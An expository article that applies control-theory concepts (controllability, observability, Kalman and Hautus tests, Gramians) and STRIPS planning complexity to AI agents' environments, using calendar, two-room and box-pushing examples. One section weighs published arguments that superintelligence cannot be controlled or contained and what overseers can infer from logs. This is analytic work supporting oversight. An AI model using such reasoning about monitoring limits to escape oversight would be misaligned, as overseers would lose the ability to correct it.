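# Controllability and Observability of AI Agents' Environments, and What Oversight Can Infer About the Agent

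## What it means to steer an environment and to infer its state

Controllability and observability are properties of systems that change over time. A system is controllable if someone can bring it from any condition to any other by choosing its inputs. It is observable if someone can work out its starting condition from its inputs and outputs. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced both terms around 1960 in control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with regulating systems such as aircraft and chemical reactors.

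The same two questions arise for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as deleting a file or paying an invoice. Most are now built around a language model. The people responsible for an agent want to know whether anyone can keep the software it operates out of harmful states, and whether anyone can tell from the records what state that software is in and what the agent was doing.

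### The loop between agent and environment

An assistant that runs a small office's shared calendar receives requests in plain language ("move Thursday's budget meeting") and has tools to list, create and delete bookings and to email attendees. The calendar service, the meeting rooms and the attendees' inboxes are its environment, which control theorists would call the plant.

Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines the state of a system, here the environment, as the smallest set of numbers that one must specify at a given time to predict the system's behaviour from then on. In the office, the state is every booking and every invitation already in somebody's inbox. How a booking was made is irrelevant unless it affects what happens later.

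An action is anything the agent does that can change the course of events. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) count a robot's motor commands, calls to other software and generated text as actions. They also separate the environment from the task. An agent can use the same calendar for many different tasks, and if it has permission to erase the calendar, it can do so whatever its user asked for.

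An observation is what the environment returns, such as a list of Thursday's bookings or the line "invitation sent". It nearly always contains less information than the state. *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) describes outputs as many-to-one functions of the state, so different states can produce the same output. For example, many different calendars could produce the reply "Room 2 is busy at ten".

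The agent makes a call, the reply joins the text that the language model reads, and the model produces the next call. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) models this cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting in steps on incomplete information. Two equations hold the part that matters here:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

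Here $x_t$ is the environment's state at step $t$, $u_t$ the input, $y_t$ the observation, and $w_t$ whatever else happens to the environment during that step.

### Controllable by whom, observable by whom

Several parties interact with the calendar, but they have different inputs and see different things. The agent proposes tool calls. A supervisor, meaning a component that permits or refuses each call before it takes effect, might block every email to an outside address. An overseer reads the logs later. None of them controls some events, such as a colleague booking a room by phone or an attendee declining an invitation.

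| | Inputs | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tool calls | The request and the tools' replies |
| Supervisor | Permission or refusal | Each proposed call, plus any facts its designers supply |
| Overseer | None at the time | The log |
| Outside events | Bookings by phone, refusals, lost messages | None that count here |

Controllability and observability therefore depend on who is acting or observing. The agent can create and delete any booking, which gives it nearly full control of the calendar. The supervisor can freeze the calendar by refusing every request, but it cannot restore a deleted booking. The agent can also list the bookings again whenever it is unsure of them, while the supervisor sees only the replies to questions the agent happened to ask.

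Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a similar distinction between governance terms. They use "control" only for operational measures, taken before or while a system runs, that aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for either policy or review after the fact, and argue that it can prevent anything only through some control. They add that auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened.

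That condition is easy to miss because software engineers use "observability" more loosely. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to mean structured logging of every model call, tool call and memory access. Such logging produces observations, but they may not determine the state. For example, even a very thorough log can fail to distinguish two calendars if the one fact that differs between them never passed through a tool.

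### The definitions

Write $\varphi(x,u)$ for the state that results when a finite sequence of inputs $u$ acts on a system in state $x$, and $Y(x,u)$ for the observations along the way. Leave outside events aside at first. A state $x'$ is reachable from $x$ if some sequence of inputs leads there:

$$\exists u:\ \varphi(x,u)=x'$$

Controllability demands this of every pair of states:

$$\forall x\ \forall x'\ \exists u:\ \varphi(x,u)=x'$$

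This is the any-state-to-any-state definition that Gilbert (1963) quotes from Kalman. Kalman's 1960 paper gives a narrower one: a system is completely controllable if some input can bring any given state to a single resting state, zero. The two definitions are equivalent for the linear systems he was studying, but they differ for a calendar in which an agent can only delete bookings. The agent can empty any calendar, but it cannot then reach any other state.

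Most people who deploy an agent do not need it to be able to produce every conceivable calendar. They want the calendar to stay within a safe set $K$, the states they regard as acceptable, whatever the outside world does:

$$\exists \pi\ \forall w\ \forall t:\ x_t \in K$$

Here $\pi$ is a party's rule for choosing inputs based on what it has seen so far, and $w$ is any possible sequence of outside events. This is usually a weaker requirement than full controllability, since the party never needs to reach most states. But controllability does not strictly imply it. For example, a lamp that blinks regardless of input can reach either state, dark or lit, from the other, but nobody can keep it dark.

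Observability concerns the starting state. A system is observable if, over a long enough run, different starting states always give different observations:

$$x \neq x' \ \Rightarrow\ Y(x,u) \neq Y(x',u)$$

*Output Selection and Observer Design for Boolean Control Networks* (2018) studies systems whose state is a list of yes-or-no facts. Its definition of observability requires every input sequence $u$ to separate each pair of states, though it notes that the literature contains several definitions. A more lenient one requires only that some input sequence separate each pair. The strict definition suits an overseer, who has to work with whatever inputs the agent chose, while the lenient one better fits an agent that can choose its own inputs. For linear systems the two definitions are equivalent, and a matrix calculation can check both observability and controllability.

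Reconstructibility concerns the current state. Two histories may begin differently, but if they look the same over a long enough run they must have ended in the same place:

$$Y(x,u) = Y(x',u) \ \Rightarrow\ \varphi(x,u) = \varphi(x',u)$$

An observable system is also reconstructible, since anyone who knows the starting state and the inputs can compute every later state. This assumes no unseen outside events. For example, a log may show exactly what was on a calendar on Monday but leave today's calendar uncertain, because a phone call on Tuesday that the log didn't record may have changed it.

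The converse fails even without phone calls. Suppose the agent runs a command that clears Friday's calendar, and the only reply is "done". Anyone reading the log knows that the calendar is now empty for Friday, but can't tell from it what was there before.

Which property matters depends on whether someone needs to know the present state or a past one. *Formal assessment of some properties of Context-Aware Systems* (2020) analyses a hydrogeological warning system and concludes that its lack of observability is not a serious problem, because people who may have to run need to know the present state, and four time steps of data are enough to determine it. A supervisor deciding on the next call is in much the same position, but somebody investigating the wiped Friday needs to know a past state.

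### Three layers of agent state

The agent also has a state, which is everything that determines its next action apart from the randomness in how language models choose words. It helps to specify which layer of that state is meant.

The outermost layer is the transcript, the running record of requests, tool calls, replies and stored notes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines the agent's state at each step as the full context window (the text available to the model) plus any persistent memory. It notes that the model receives only the part of this state selected by the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools. An overseer who finds "never email clients" in the memory file therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the line was in the model's input when it emailed a client.

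Kalman's concepts apply fairly directly at the level below the transcript, to the activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it computes. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) examines how far inputs can steer the running internal state that Mamba, a language model, keeps as it reads, and how far outputs reflect that state.

The remaining layer consists of the beliefs and aims that people attribute to the agent, such as believing that the booking was a duplicate or trying to free up the room. No tool reports these, so people infer them from the transcript or the activations. Even a complete transcript in which the agent wrote "removing duplicate" does not settle whether it believed the booking was one. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives the goal its own symbol, alongside the plant's state and the agent's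 memory. However, the goal in that paper is an explicit signal defined by the equations, whereas a language model comes with no variable labelled as its goal.

Control-theoretic papers on agents also differ over what the plant is. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) treats the language model itself as the plant and the selection of text that goes into it as the controlled quantity. The same paper lists other work from 2026 in which the controlled quantity is the choice of tool, the choice of action or the harness's code, and again not the state of the calendar.

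### What the borrowed vocabulary proves

In writing on AI safety, "controllability" often means that an agent obeys people, above all that it stops on command, rather than that an environment can be moved between states. Researchers test this by giving agents stop orders. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), a survey arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI, illustrates this use with a self-driving car and the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout.

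All four describe how the car's software treats its passenger. Kalman's controllability concerns whether the steering and brakes can get the car from one position and speed to another. Software that obeys every order still can't stop a car on sheet ice, and good brakes don't help if the software ignores the order to stop. Likewise, if a calendar agent stops as soon as its user objects, the invitations it has already sent are still out.

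Yampolskiy's proof that safe explicit control is impossible concerns only control in the sense of obedience. It considers an AI that is ordered to disobey. If the AI obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has again failed to follow an order. This shows that no agent can follow every possible order, but people who want an agent to obey the order "stop" don't need it to follow every order.

The survey then turns to established results from thirteen fields, starting with control theory. It lists uncontrollability and unobservability among that field's "well-known impossibility results", and argues that control theory is "directly applicable" even to superintelligence because any controlled system can be redesigned to have a separate regulator. But Kalman proved a test for controllability that some systems pass and others fail, not that systems in general are uncontrollable. His proof applies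 to systems that meet two assumptions he called "very restrictive but standard": the state is a point in a finite-dimensional vector space, and it changes linearly with the previous state and the inputs. Separating out the regulator does not make a system meet those assumptions, and a system that does meet them is uncontrollable only if it fails the test.

Another borrowed result is Conant and Ashby's theorem that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be a model of what it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem applies only to the best possible regulator. A gate that refuses every deletion is a cruder regulator that needs no model of the agent.

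The most serious borrowing comes from computer science. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) applies the same reasoning to safety. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do harm, it could be given a program that runs a second program and then, if the second one finishes, does something harmful. The checker's answer would reveal whether the second program ever finishes, which Turing showed no procedure can determine for all programs.

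Yampolskiy concedes that engineers design a particular AI and need not cope with an arbitrary one, but argues that the first general AI will probably not be built with safety in mind. A leading machine-learning conference draws some 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so he estimates that about 1% of researchers care about safety. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as a colleague, he puts the chance that they build the first general AI at about 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of facing an arbitrary AI.

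The argument depends on using "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem it means that the procedure must work for every program, while in the headcount it means that the builders were careless. A carelessly built program is still one particular program, and the theorem does not rule out proving things about it. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues try to apply the theorem to a single system by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as a subroutine. CSER replies that engineers could build it not to.

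Careless programs can still be hard to check, and CSER grants that complex software can have consequences that are unpredictable in practice. Yampolskiy is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. Office calendars lie somewhere between the two. Applying a general impossibility theorem to a calendar requires showing that the calendar, agent and supervisor together meet the theorem's conditions. Rice's theorem, for example, assumes programs with unlimited memory. If a calendar has finitely many possible states, an exhaustive search can in principle determine which are reachable, but the number of states is an obstacle.

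## Two coupled rooms: the tests for continuous linear systems

The classical tests for controllability and observability apply to linear systems, where the rate of change of each state variable is a weighted sum of all the state variables and the inputs. Two neighbouring rooms with one cooler and one thermometer show how the tests work, and how a system can pass them and still be impossible to steer in practice.

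Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rooms' temperatures, in degrees above a constant outdoor temperature. For every degree above the outdoors, a room loses one degree per hour through its outer wall. For every degree of difference between the rooms, the warmer one also loses one degree per hour to the colder one, which gains as much. So $x_1' = -x_1 + (x_2 - x_1)$, where the prime means the rate of change per hour, and room 2 follows the same rule with the indices swapped. In matrix form:

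$$x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $u$ is the cooler's setting. It can be positive or negative because the cooler can run in reverse as a heater, and for now it can be any size. $B = (b_1, b_2)$ lists how strongly the cooler acts on each room, and $C$ lists how much each room contributes to the thermometer's reading $y$.

### Steering the temperatures

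A cooler in room 1 has $B = (1,0)$. It affects room 2 only through the wall, but that is enough. By the Kalman rank condition, a system with $n$ state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$, which means that its columns point in $n$ independent directions. Here

$$[B, AB] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 2. The first column is the cooler's direct effect, and the second shows how the rooms pass that effect on. If one cooler serves both rooms equally, $B = (1,1)$ and $AB = (-1,-1)$. The two columns lie on one line, so the rank is 1. The cooler can move the temperatures up or down together but can't change the difference between them.

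To see why the test works, start with both rooms at the outdoor temperature. The state at time $T$ is the sum of everything the cooler has done, with each contribution altered by the time it has had to spread and fade:

$$x(T) = \int_0^T e^{A(T-t)}B\,u(t)\,dt$$

*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) expands the exponential as a power series, which turns the integral into a combination of $B$, $AB$, $A^2B$ and so on. Terms after $A^{n-1}B$ add no new directions because every matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. For the rooms, $A^2 = -4A - 3I$, so $A^2B$ is a linear combination of $AB$ and $B$. If the columns of these matrices have no component in some direction, no input can move the state in that direction.

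Conversely, suppose the columns of $B, AB, A^2B, \dots$ span the whole space. If no input could move the state along some direction $w$, then $w^{\mathsf T}e^{At}B$ would be zero at all times, and so would all its derivatives. At $t=0$, the function and its derivatives are $w^{\mathsf T}B$, $w^{\mathsf T}AB$, $w^{\mathsf T}A^2B$ and so on, so $w$ would be perpendicular to every column. This is impossible because the columns span the whole space.

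The rank condition gives a yes or a no. The Hautus test also identifies what escapes control. It relies on combinations of the state variables that evolve independently of the rest. The rooms have two, the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$:

$$s' = -s + (b_1 + b_2)\,u, \qquad d' = -3d + (b_1 - b_2)\,u$$

The rates $-1$ and $-3$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. With the shared cooler, $b_1 = b_2$, so $u$ drops out of the second equation.

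For a general linear system, the test requires $[\lambda I - A,\ B]$ to have rank $n$ for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$, real or complex. The rank is lower than $n$ exactly when some nonzero $w$ satisfies both $w^{\mathsf T}A = \lambda w^{\mathsf T}$ and $w^{\mathsf T}B = 0$, in which case the input has no effect on $w^{\mathsf T}x$. Such a $w$ exists whenever the controllability matrix $[B,\ AB,\ \dots,\ A^{n-1}B]$ has rank below $n$, because the vectors perpendicular to all its columns form a nonzero space that $A^{\mathsf T}$ maps into itself, and such a space always contains an eigenvector of $A^{\mathsf T}$.

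The leaky wall makes the rooms easier to control. With perfect insulation between them, $A$ becomes $-I$ and both rooms cool at the same rate. However the cooler divides its effect between the rooms, it cannot change the combination $b_2x_1 - b_1x_2$, so the pair is not controllable even when each room is controllable on its own. Kalman used an equivalent system in 1960 to show that a single input is sometimes not enough. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, gives nearly the same example as a warning about his own test, an early form of the Hautus test that assumes all the eigenvalues differ. Gilbert also proved that a chain of systems, each feeding its output to the next, can be uncontrollable even when every system in it is controllable.

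### Reading the temperatures

A thermometer in room 1 has $C = (1,0)$, so its reading $y$ is $x_1$. The reading changes at the rate $y' = -2x_1 + x_2 + b_1u$, so anyone who knows the cooler's setting $u$ can compute $x_2 = y' + 2y - b_1u$. The general test stacks $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ as rows and again requires rank $n$. The rows here are $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$, which have rank 2, so the system is observable.

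A sensor that reports only the sum has $C = (1,1)$ and $CA = (-1,-1)$, so the observability matrix has rank 1. Rooms at 4 and 0 degrees give the same reading as two rooms at 2 degrees, and always will, because the sum follows its own equation. Running the cooler doesn't help tell the two cases apart, because it adds the same known amount to both readings. This is why the strict and lenient definitions of observability agree for linear systems.

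The sensor calculation repeats the cooler calculation with rows in place of columns. This is an example of duality, which means that the pair $(A, C)$ is observable exactly when $(A^{\mathsf T}, C^{\mathsf T})$ is controllable. Duality holds because transposing the stack of rows gives the controllability matrix of the transposed system, and a matrix has the same rank as its transpose. Liu and Barabási point out that if the system is drawn as a network, with an arrow wherever one variable affects another, transposing $A$ reverses every arrow.

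This reversal doesn't show in the two-room example because each room affects the other equally. If a fan instead blew air from room 1 into room 2 and nothing flowed back, a cooler could steer both temperatures only from room 1, and a thermometer could reveal both only from room 2.

### When the unsteerable part dies out

Failing the rank test does not always matter. With the shared cooler, the difference follows $d' = -3d$, so it shrinks to 5% of its starting value within an hour and to about 0.25% within two. Control theorists call a system stabilizable if everything the input cannot steer dies out by itself, and detectable if everything the sensors cannot reveal dies out by itself. The Hautus test checks for stabilizability, and its dual for detectability, when applied only to eigenvalues whose real part is zero or positive. The two rooms have no such eigenvalues, so they would be stabilizable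 even without a cooler.

That may still not be enough for someone who has to keep the rooms within a safe set. If a rack of computers warms room 1 by 6 degrees per hour, the equation becomes $d' = -3d + 6$, and the difference settles at 2 degrees. The shared cooler then cannot keep the rooms within one degree of each other.

Now put a heat pump in the shared wall and wire it backwards. For every degree of difference it takes two degrees per hour from the colder room and gives them to the warmer one. The matrix becomes

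$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum still decays at rate 1, but when the cooler is shared the difference now obeys $d' = d$, so a difference of a tenth of a degree grows to about 15 degrees in five hours. Yet $AB$ is again $(-1,-1)$, so $[B, AB]$ is the same matrix as before. The eigenvalues show whether the difference decays or grows, which the rank condition alone can't.

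Moving the cooler to room 1 makes the faulty building controllable if the cooler is strong enough. If it can change the temperature of room 1 by at most one degree per hour, the difference obeys $d' = d + u$ with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. When the difference is one degree, full power only holds it steady, and a larger difference grows whatever the cooler does. Kalman states the general result that, when the input has a maximum size, a controllable system can return to rest from any distance in directions where deviations do not grow by themselves, but only from a limited distance in directions where they do.

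### What inputs and readings reveal

The two coolers and two sensors combine in four ways, and each treats the temperature difference differently:

| | Sensor in room 1 | Sensor of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler in room 1 | Steerable and visible | Steerable but invisible |
| Shared cooler | Visible but not steerable | Neither |

The Kalman decomposition extends this to any linear system. A change of coordinates splits the state into four parts, according to whether each is controllable, observable, both or neither. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both controllable and observable.

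With the shared cooler and the sum sensor, the reading obeys $y' = -y + 2u$ both in the sound building and in the one with the backwards heat pump. Someone could try every possible sequence of cooler settings and log every reading without being able to tell the two buildings apart, even while one room in the second building freezes and the other overheats. Gilbert calls such cases hidden instabilities. He warns that a variable absent from the readings may grow until it damages the system, or until effects that the linear model left out become important.

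### Estimating first, steering second

A controller rarely sees the whole state. The usual remedy is an observer, which is a simulation of the system that runs alongside the real one and corrects itself from the readings. If $\hat x$ is the simulated state, then

$$\hat x' = A\hat x + Bu + L(y - C\hat x), \qquad u = -K\hat x$$

where $L$ sets how strongly the simulation reacts to a wrong prediction and $K$ sets how the cooler reacts to the estimate. Subtracting the simulation from the real system shows that the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$ obeys $\varepsilon' = (A - LC)\varepsilon$. The input has cancelled, because the rooms and the simulation both received it.

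The eigenvalues of the whole arrangement are those of $A - BK$ together with those of $A - LC$, so one can design $L$ without considering $K$, and design $K$ as if the state were fully visible. This is the separation principle. In the building with the faulty heat pump, with cooler and thermometer both in room 1, $K = (3,-3)$ gives $A - BK$ the eigenvalues $-1$ and $-2$, and $L = (3,-3)^{\mathsf T}$ gives $A - LC$ the same eigenvalues. Both the difference and the error in estimating it then decay to zero. A suitable $K$ exists whenever the system is stabilizable, and a suitable $L$ exists whenever it is detectable.

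The cancellation works only if the observer knows every input. If someone also switches on an unlogged heater with effect $Bv$, the error obeys $\varepsilon' = (A - LC)\varepsilon + Bv$ and may not shrink to zero. The unlogged phone call leaves the office calendar uncertain in the same way.

### Controllable at what cost

No real cooler cools both rooms exactly equally. Let $B = (1, 1+e)$, where $e$ is a small positive mismatch. The determinant of $[B, AB]$ is $-2e - e^2$, which is not zero, so the rank is 2 and the system passes the test. But $d' = -3d - eu$, so the cooler affects the difference $d$ only through the mismatch, and the input needed to change $d$ grows as $1/e$ as $e$ shrinks.

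The controllability Gramian measures this effort:

$$W = \int_0^T e^{At}BB^{\mathsf T}e^{A^{\mathsf T}t}\,dt$$

The matrix $W$ adds up how far a push of fixed size moves the state in each direction, over all the times the push could come. The system is controllable exactly when $W$ has an inverse. If we measure effort by the integral of $u^2$, the least effort needed to bring the system from rest to a state $x$ in time $T$ is $x^{\mathsf T}W^{-1}x$. Control theorists call this integral energy, even when it is unrelated to physical energy.

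Suppose we want room 1 to be half a degree above the outdoor temperature and room 2 half a degree below it at a set time. With the cooler in room 1 and unlimited time to prepare, the minimum energy is 24. The lowest-energy schedule cools room 1 gently for hours and then heats it hard for the last 21 minutes, with $u$ reaching 12 degrees per hour at the end. With the nearly shared cooler, the minimum energy is $24/e^2$, and the lowest-energy schedule is the same except that every setting has the opposite sign and is $1/e$ times as large. With a 1% mismatch ($e = 0.01$), the cooler would have to finish at 1,200 degrees per hour.

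The same problem affects sensors. A thermometer with $C = (1, 1+e)$ passes the observability test, but with a 1% mismatch, if one room is half a degree above the outdoor temperature and the other half a degree below, the reading changes by only 0.005 degrees, too little for an ordinary thermometer to detect. An observability Gramian, built from $C$ in the same way, measures how strongly each starting state affects the readings.

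Long chains can have this problem without any near-symmetry. In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) analyse a row of $n$ nodes in which each passes half its value to the next at every step, with a single input at the first. The row is controllable at any length, but reaching the hardest states takes energy $4^{n-1}$, which is 262,144 for ten nodes. According to *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain* (2019), brain networks are also controllable from any single region, but steering them can take very large control energy.

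People often summarise the Gramian with a single number. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) relates the smallest eigenvalue to the hardest direction to steer, the trace of the inverse to the average energy needed, and the trace of the Gramian itself to average controllability over all directions. With unlimited time, the trace is 1 for the exactly shared cooler and 1/3 for the cooler in room 1. The shared cooler has the higher trace because it strongly affects the sum, even though it can't steer the difference at all. Pasqualetti and colleagues warn that maximising the trace does not ensure controllability, and they use the smallest eigenvalue instead.

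### Tests that need only the wiring

Often we know which variables affect which, but not the numbers in $A$ and $B$. C.-T. Lin developed a test for this case in 1974. A system is structurally controllable if some choice of values for its nonzero entries makes it controllable, and in that case almost every choice does. As Liu and Barabási present Lin's theorem, a network fails the test only if it contains a variable that no path of arrows reaches from an input, or a group of variables acted on by fewer variables and inputs than the group has members. For example, if only a single hub acts on two other variables, the inputs cannot steer those two independently.

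The exactly shared cooler passes Lin's test because it has arrows to both rooms and a slight change to $b_2$ makes the system controllable. Chan and Shachter (2013), in *Structural Controllability and Observability in Influence Diagrams*, qualify results of this kind with "except in rare coincidence". But such coincidences are common in buildings and software, because people install identical vents and run identical copies of a program. Pasqualetti and colleagues object that structural results may fail under symmetry. They add that if every node affects itself and paths lead from each node to every other, any single node passes the test as the control point, so the test distinguishes little.

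Some structures allow a firmer conclusion. With the cooler in room 1 only, the determinant of $[B, AB]$ equals the coupling from room 1 to room 2, so the rooms are controllable whenever that coupling is nonzero.

Chan and Shachter apply the structural approach to influence diagrams, which are networks of decisions, uncertain quantities and the relations between them. In one example, a factory heats a silicon wafer in an oven and carries it to a chemical bath. The wafer loses heat on the way, and the amount depends on the room's temperature and the travel time. The diagram alone shows that a more accurate oven won't give an accurate wafer temperature, because the unknown heat loss also affects it. Once a conveyor belt fixes the travel time and a thermometer measures the room's temperature, the factory can calculate the loss and set the oven slightly higher to compensate. The wafer's temperature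 is then controllable with the same oven, because the heat loss is observable.

The list of permissions in an AI agent's environment is a wiring diagram of this sort, since it shows which tools can change which data. If no path leads from the agent's tools to a record, the agent cannot alter that record. This half of Lin's theorem holds even if the environment is not linear. The other half depends on linear algebra, so a path shows only that influence is possible.

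### Nonlinear systems

Most real systems are nonlinear, and the tests apply to them only locally. If a system's linear approximation around a resting point passes the rank test, small inputs can steer the real system between states near that point, as Liu and Barabási explain. The test does not settle whether inputs can steer it between states further away.

Failing the test is even less conclusive. In a linear approximation of a car standing with its wheels straight, the driver can roll the car and turn the wheels but cannot change its heading or move it sideways, although drivers do both when they park. Steering, driving, steering back and reversing leaves the car slightly displaced in a direction that neither control produces alone. If each of the four steps lasts a short time $\tau$, the displacement is proportional to $\tau^2$, so a linear approximation leaves it out. Liu and Barabási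 show that their model of a car is controllable everywhere.

They also give the example $x_1' = x_2^2$ and $x_2' = u$. From any starting point, the input can bring the system to a whole two-dimensional region of nearby states, but it can never decrease $x_1$, because $x_2^2$ is never negative.

Observability has the same limits. Suppose a thermometer shows how far a room is from the outdoor temperature, but not whether it is above or below. Near 2 degrees above, it distinguishes neighbouring temperatures, but it gives the same reading at 2 degrees above and 2 degrees below. A short burst of heating distinguishes these two cases, since the reading rises if the room is above the outdoor temperature and falls if it is below. The separation principle fails here because the choice of input affects how much can be inferred from the readings.

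Even these local results require inputs that can be made arbitrarily small, with correspondingly small effects. A cooler meets this requirement because it can run at a hundredth of its power, but an agent with access to a calendar can only delete a booking or leave it in place.

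## A box-pushing puzzle: dead ends and one-way actions in symbolic domains

A worker stands somewhere to the left of a box in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. The worker can walk in either direction and, when next to the box, can push it one cell to the right, but can't pull it or climb over it. A push moves the box a whole cell or not at all, so the tests from the two rooms don't apply. But the puzzle is small enough that we can work out by hand which arrangements of worker and box the worker can reach.

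The state consists of two positions. There are ten states, which fall into four groups according to where the box is:

| Box | Worker | States | If the goal is the box in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | Cell 1 | 1 | Goal within reach |
| Cell 3 | Cell 1 or 2 | 2 | Goal within reach |
| Cell 4 | Cells 1 to 3 | 3 | Goal achieved |
| Cell 5 | Cells 1 to 4 | 4 | Dead end |

The worker can get from any state in a group to any other by walking. Each push leads to the next group, and no action leads back, so the system is not controllable. The four states with the box in cell 5 are dead ends, because the box can never return to cell 4.

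Yet the worker can stay within the other six states for ever by never making the last push, even if the worker has to move at every step. With the box in cell 2, the only possible move is a push, but after that the worker can pace between cells 1 and 2 indefinitely.

### Facts and actions

Symbolic planning is the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions in systems like this one. It describes a state as a list of facts, such as "worker in cell 2" or "box in cell 3", each of them true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. For example, pushing the box from cell 3 to cell 4 requires the worker to be in cell 2 and the box in cell 3. It makes "worker in cell 3" and "box in cell 4" true, and makes the two earlier facts false. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true before an action $a$,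 the set afterwards is

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ those it makes true. Planning researchers call this notation STRIPS, after a planning program from 1971.

Classical planning, the basic form of AI planning, assumes an environment that is "fully controllable, observable, deterministic, and static" (Alnazer and Georgievski, 2023, *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains*). The corridor meets these assumptions but isn't controllable in Kalman's sense. In planning, "fully controllable" seems to mean only that the agent decides which action comes next.

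### Reachability in place of rank

The puzzle can be drawn as a graph with a point for each of the ten states and an arrow for each action the worker can take in each state. There are fifteen arrows, twelve for steps and three for pushes. Following the arrows from a given state until no new states turn up finds every state reachable from it. This search replaces the rank test.

Controllability requires a path from every state to every other. Two searches from any one state are enough to check this, one following the arrows forward and the other following them backward. If both searches reach every state, any state can reach any other through the starting state. From the state with the box in cell 2, the forward search reaches all ten states, but the backward search reaches only the starting state.

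A graph that fails the test still divides into strongly connected components, the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. In the corridor, these are the four groups. Like the Hautus test for linear systems, they show where control fails as well as whether it does. If we shrink each component to a point, the remaining arrows never form a loop, because components on a loop would all be one component. An agent that leaves a component therefore cannot return.

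Finding dead ends takes one more search, backwards from the goal. In the corridor, this search finds six states, and the four it misses are the dead ends. Which states are dead ends depends on the goal. There are none if the worker wants the box in cell 5, and nine if the worker wants it in cell 2.

### Too many states to search

This graph is too large to draw for a realistic environment, because $n$ facts allow up to $2^n$ states. A program that checks a billion states per second would take about 13 days to check them all with 50 facts and 40 trillion years with 100. As Son, Baral and colleagues explain in *Domain-Dependent Knowledge in Answer Set Planning*, listing the outcome of every action in every state takes space exponential in the number of facts. Planners therefore work from the short descriptions of the actions and explore only parts of the graph.

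Planning remains hard even when the domain's description is short. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method solves every instance of them.

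The proof that planning belongs to PSPACE uses a search that needs very little memory. To decide whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, the search tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half the same way, with a limit of $N/2$ steps. After about $\log_2 N$ halvings, each check covers a single action. For 100 facts, the search stores only a few hundred states at a time, which fit into a few kilobytes, but it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

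Planning is among the hardest problems in the class because actions can simulate a computer. Bylander turns each symbol on a machine's tape into a fact and each step of its program into a set of actions, so a plan exists exactly when the machine reaches its accepting state. Deciding what an agent can reach with simple actions is therefore as hard as predicting the outcome of any computation with limited memory. It is still easier than the problem in Rice's theorem, which no procedure can solve.

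Much of the difficulty comes from actions that make facts false. If actions can only make facts true, every useful step adds at least one, so the shortest plan has no more steps than there are facts. The problem is then NP-complete, which means a proposed plan is quick to check, though finding one may still be slow. However, an agent in such an environment can never undo a change to the state.

Bylander also found cases that a computer can always solve quickly, such as when every action changes a single fact and no precondition requires a fact to be false. The planner can then take all the actions that make facts true before any that make facts false, much as one can rearrange any towers of blocks by unstacking them all and then building the new ones. If the restrictions change slightly, so that each action has one precondition and one effect, either of which may be negative, planning is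 NP-hard. Nobody yet knows whether it is NP-complete, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

These results concern the worst case, and planning programs solve many large problems in seconds. But a plan can be long even when the question of controllability has a short answer. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) gives the Tower of Hanoi as a puzzle in which every variable is reversible but solutions can be exponentially long. A player can get from any arrangement of the disks to any other, but moving a tower of 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

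### Checking one action at a time

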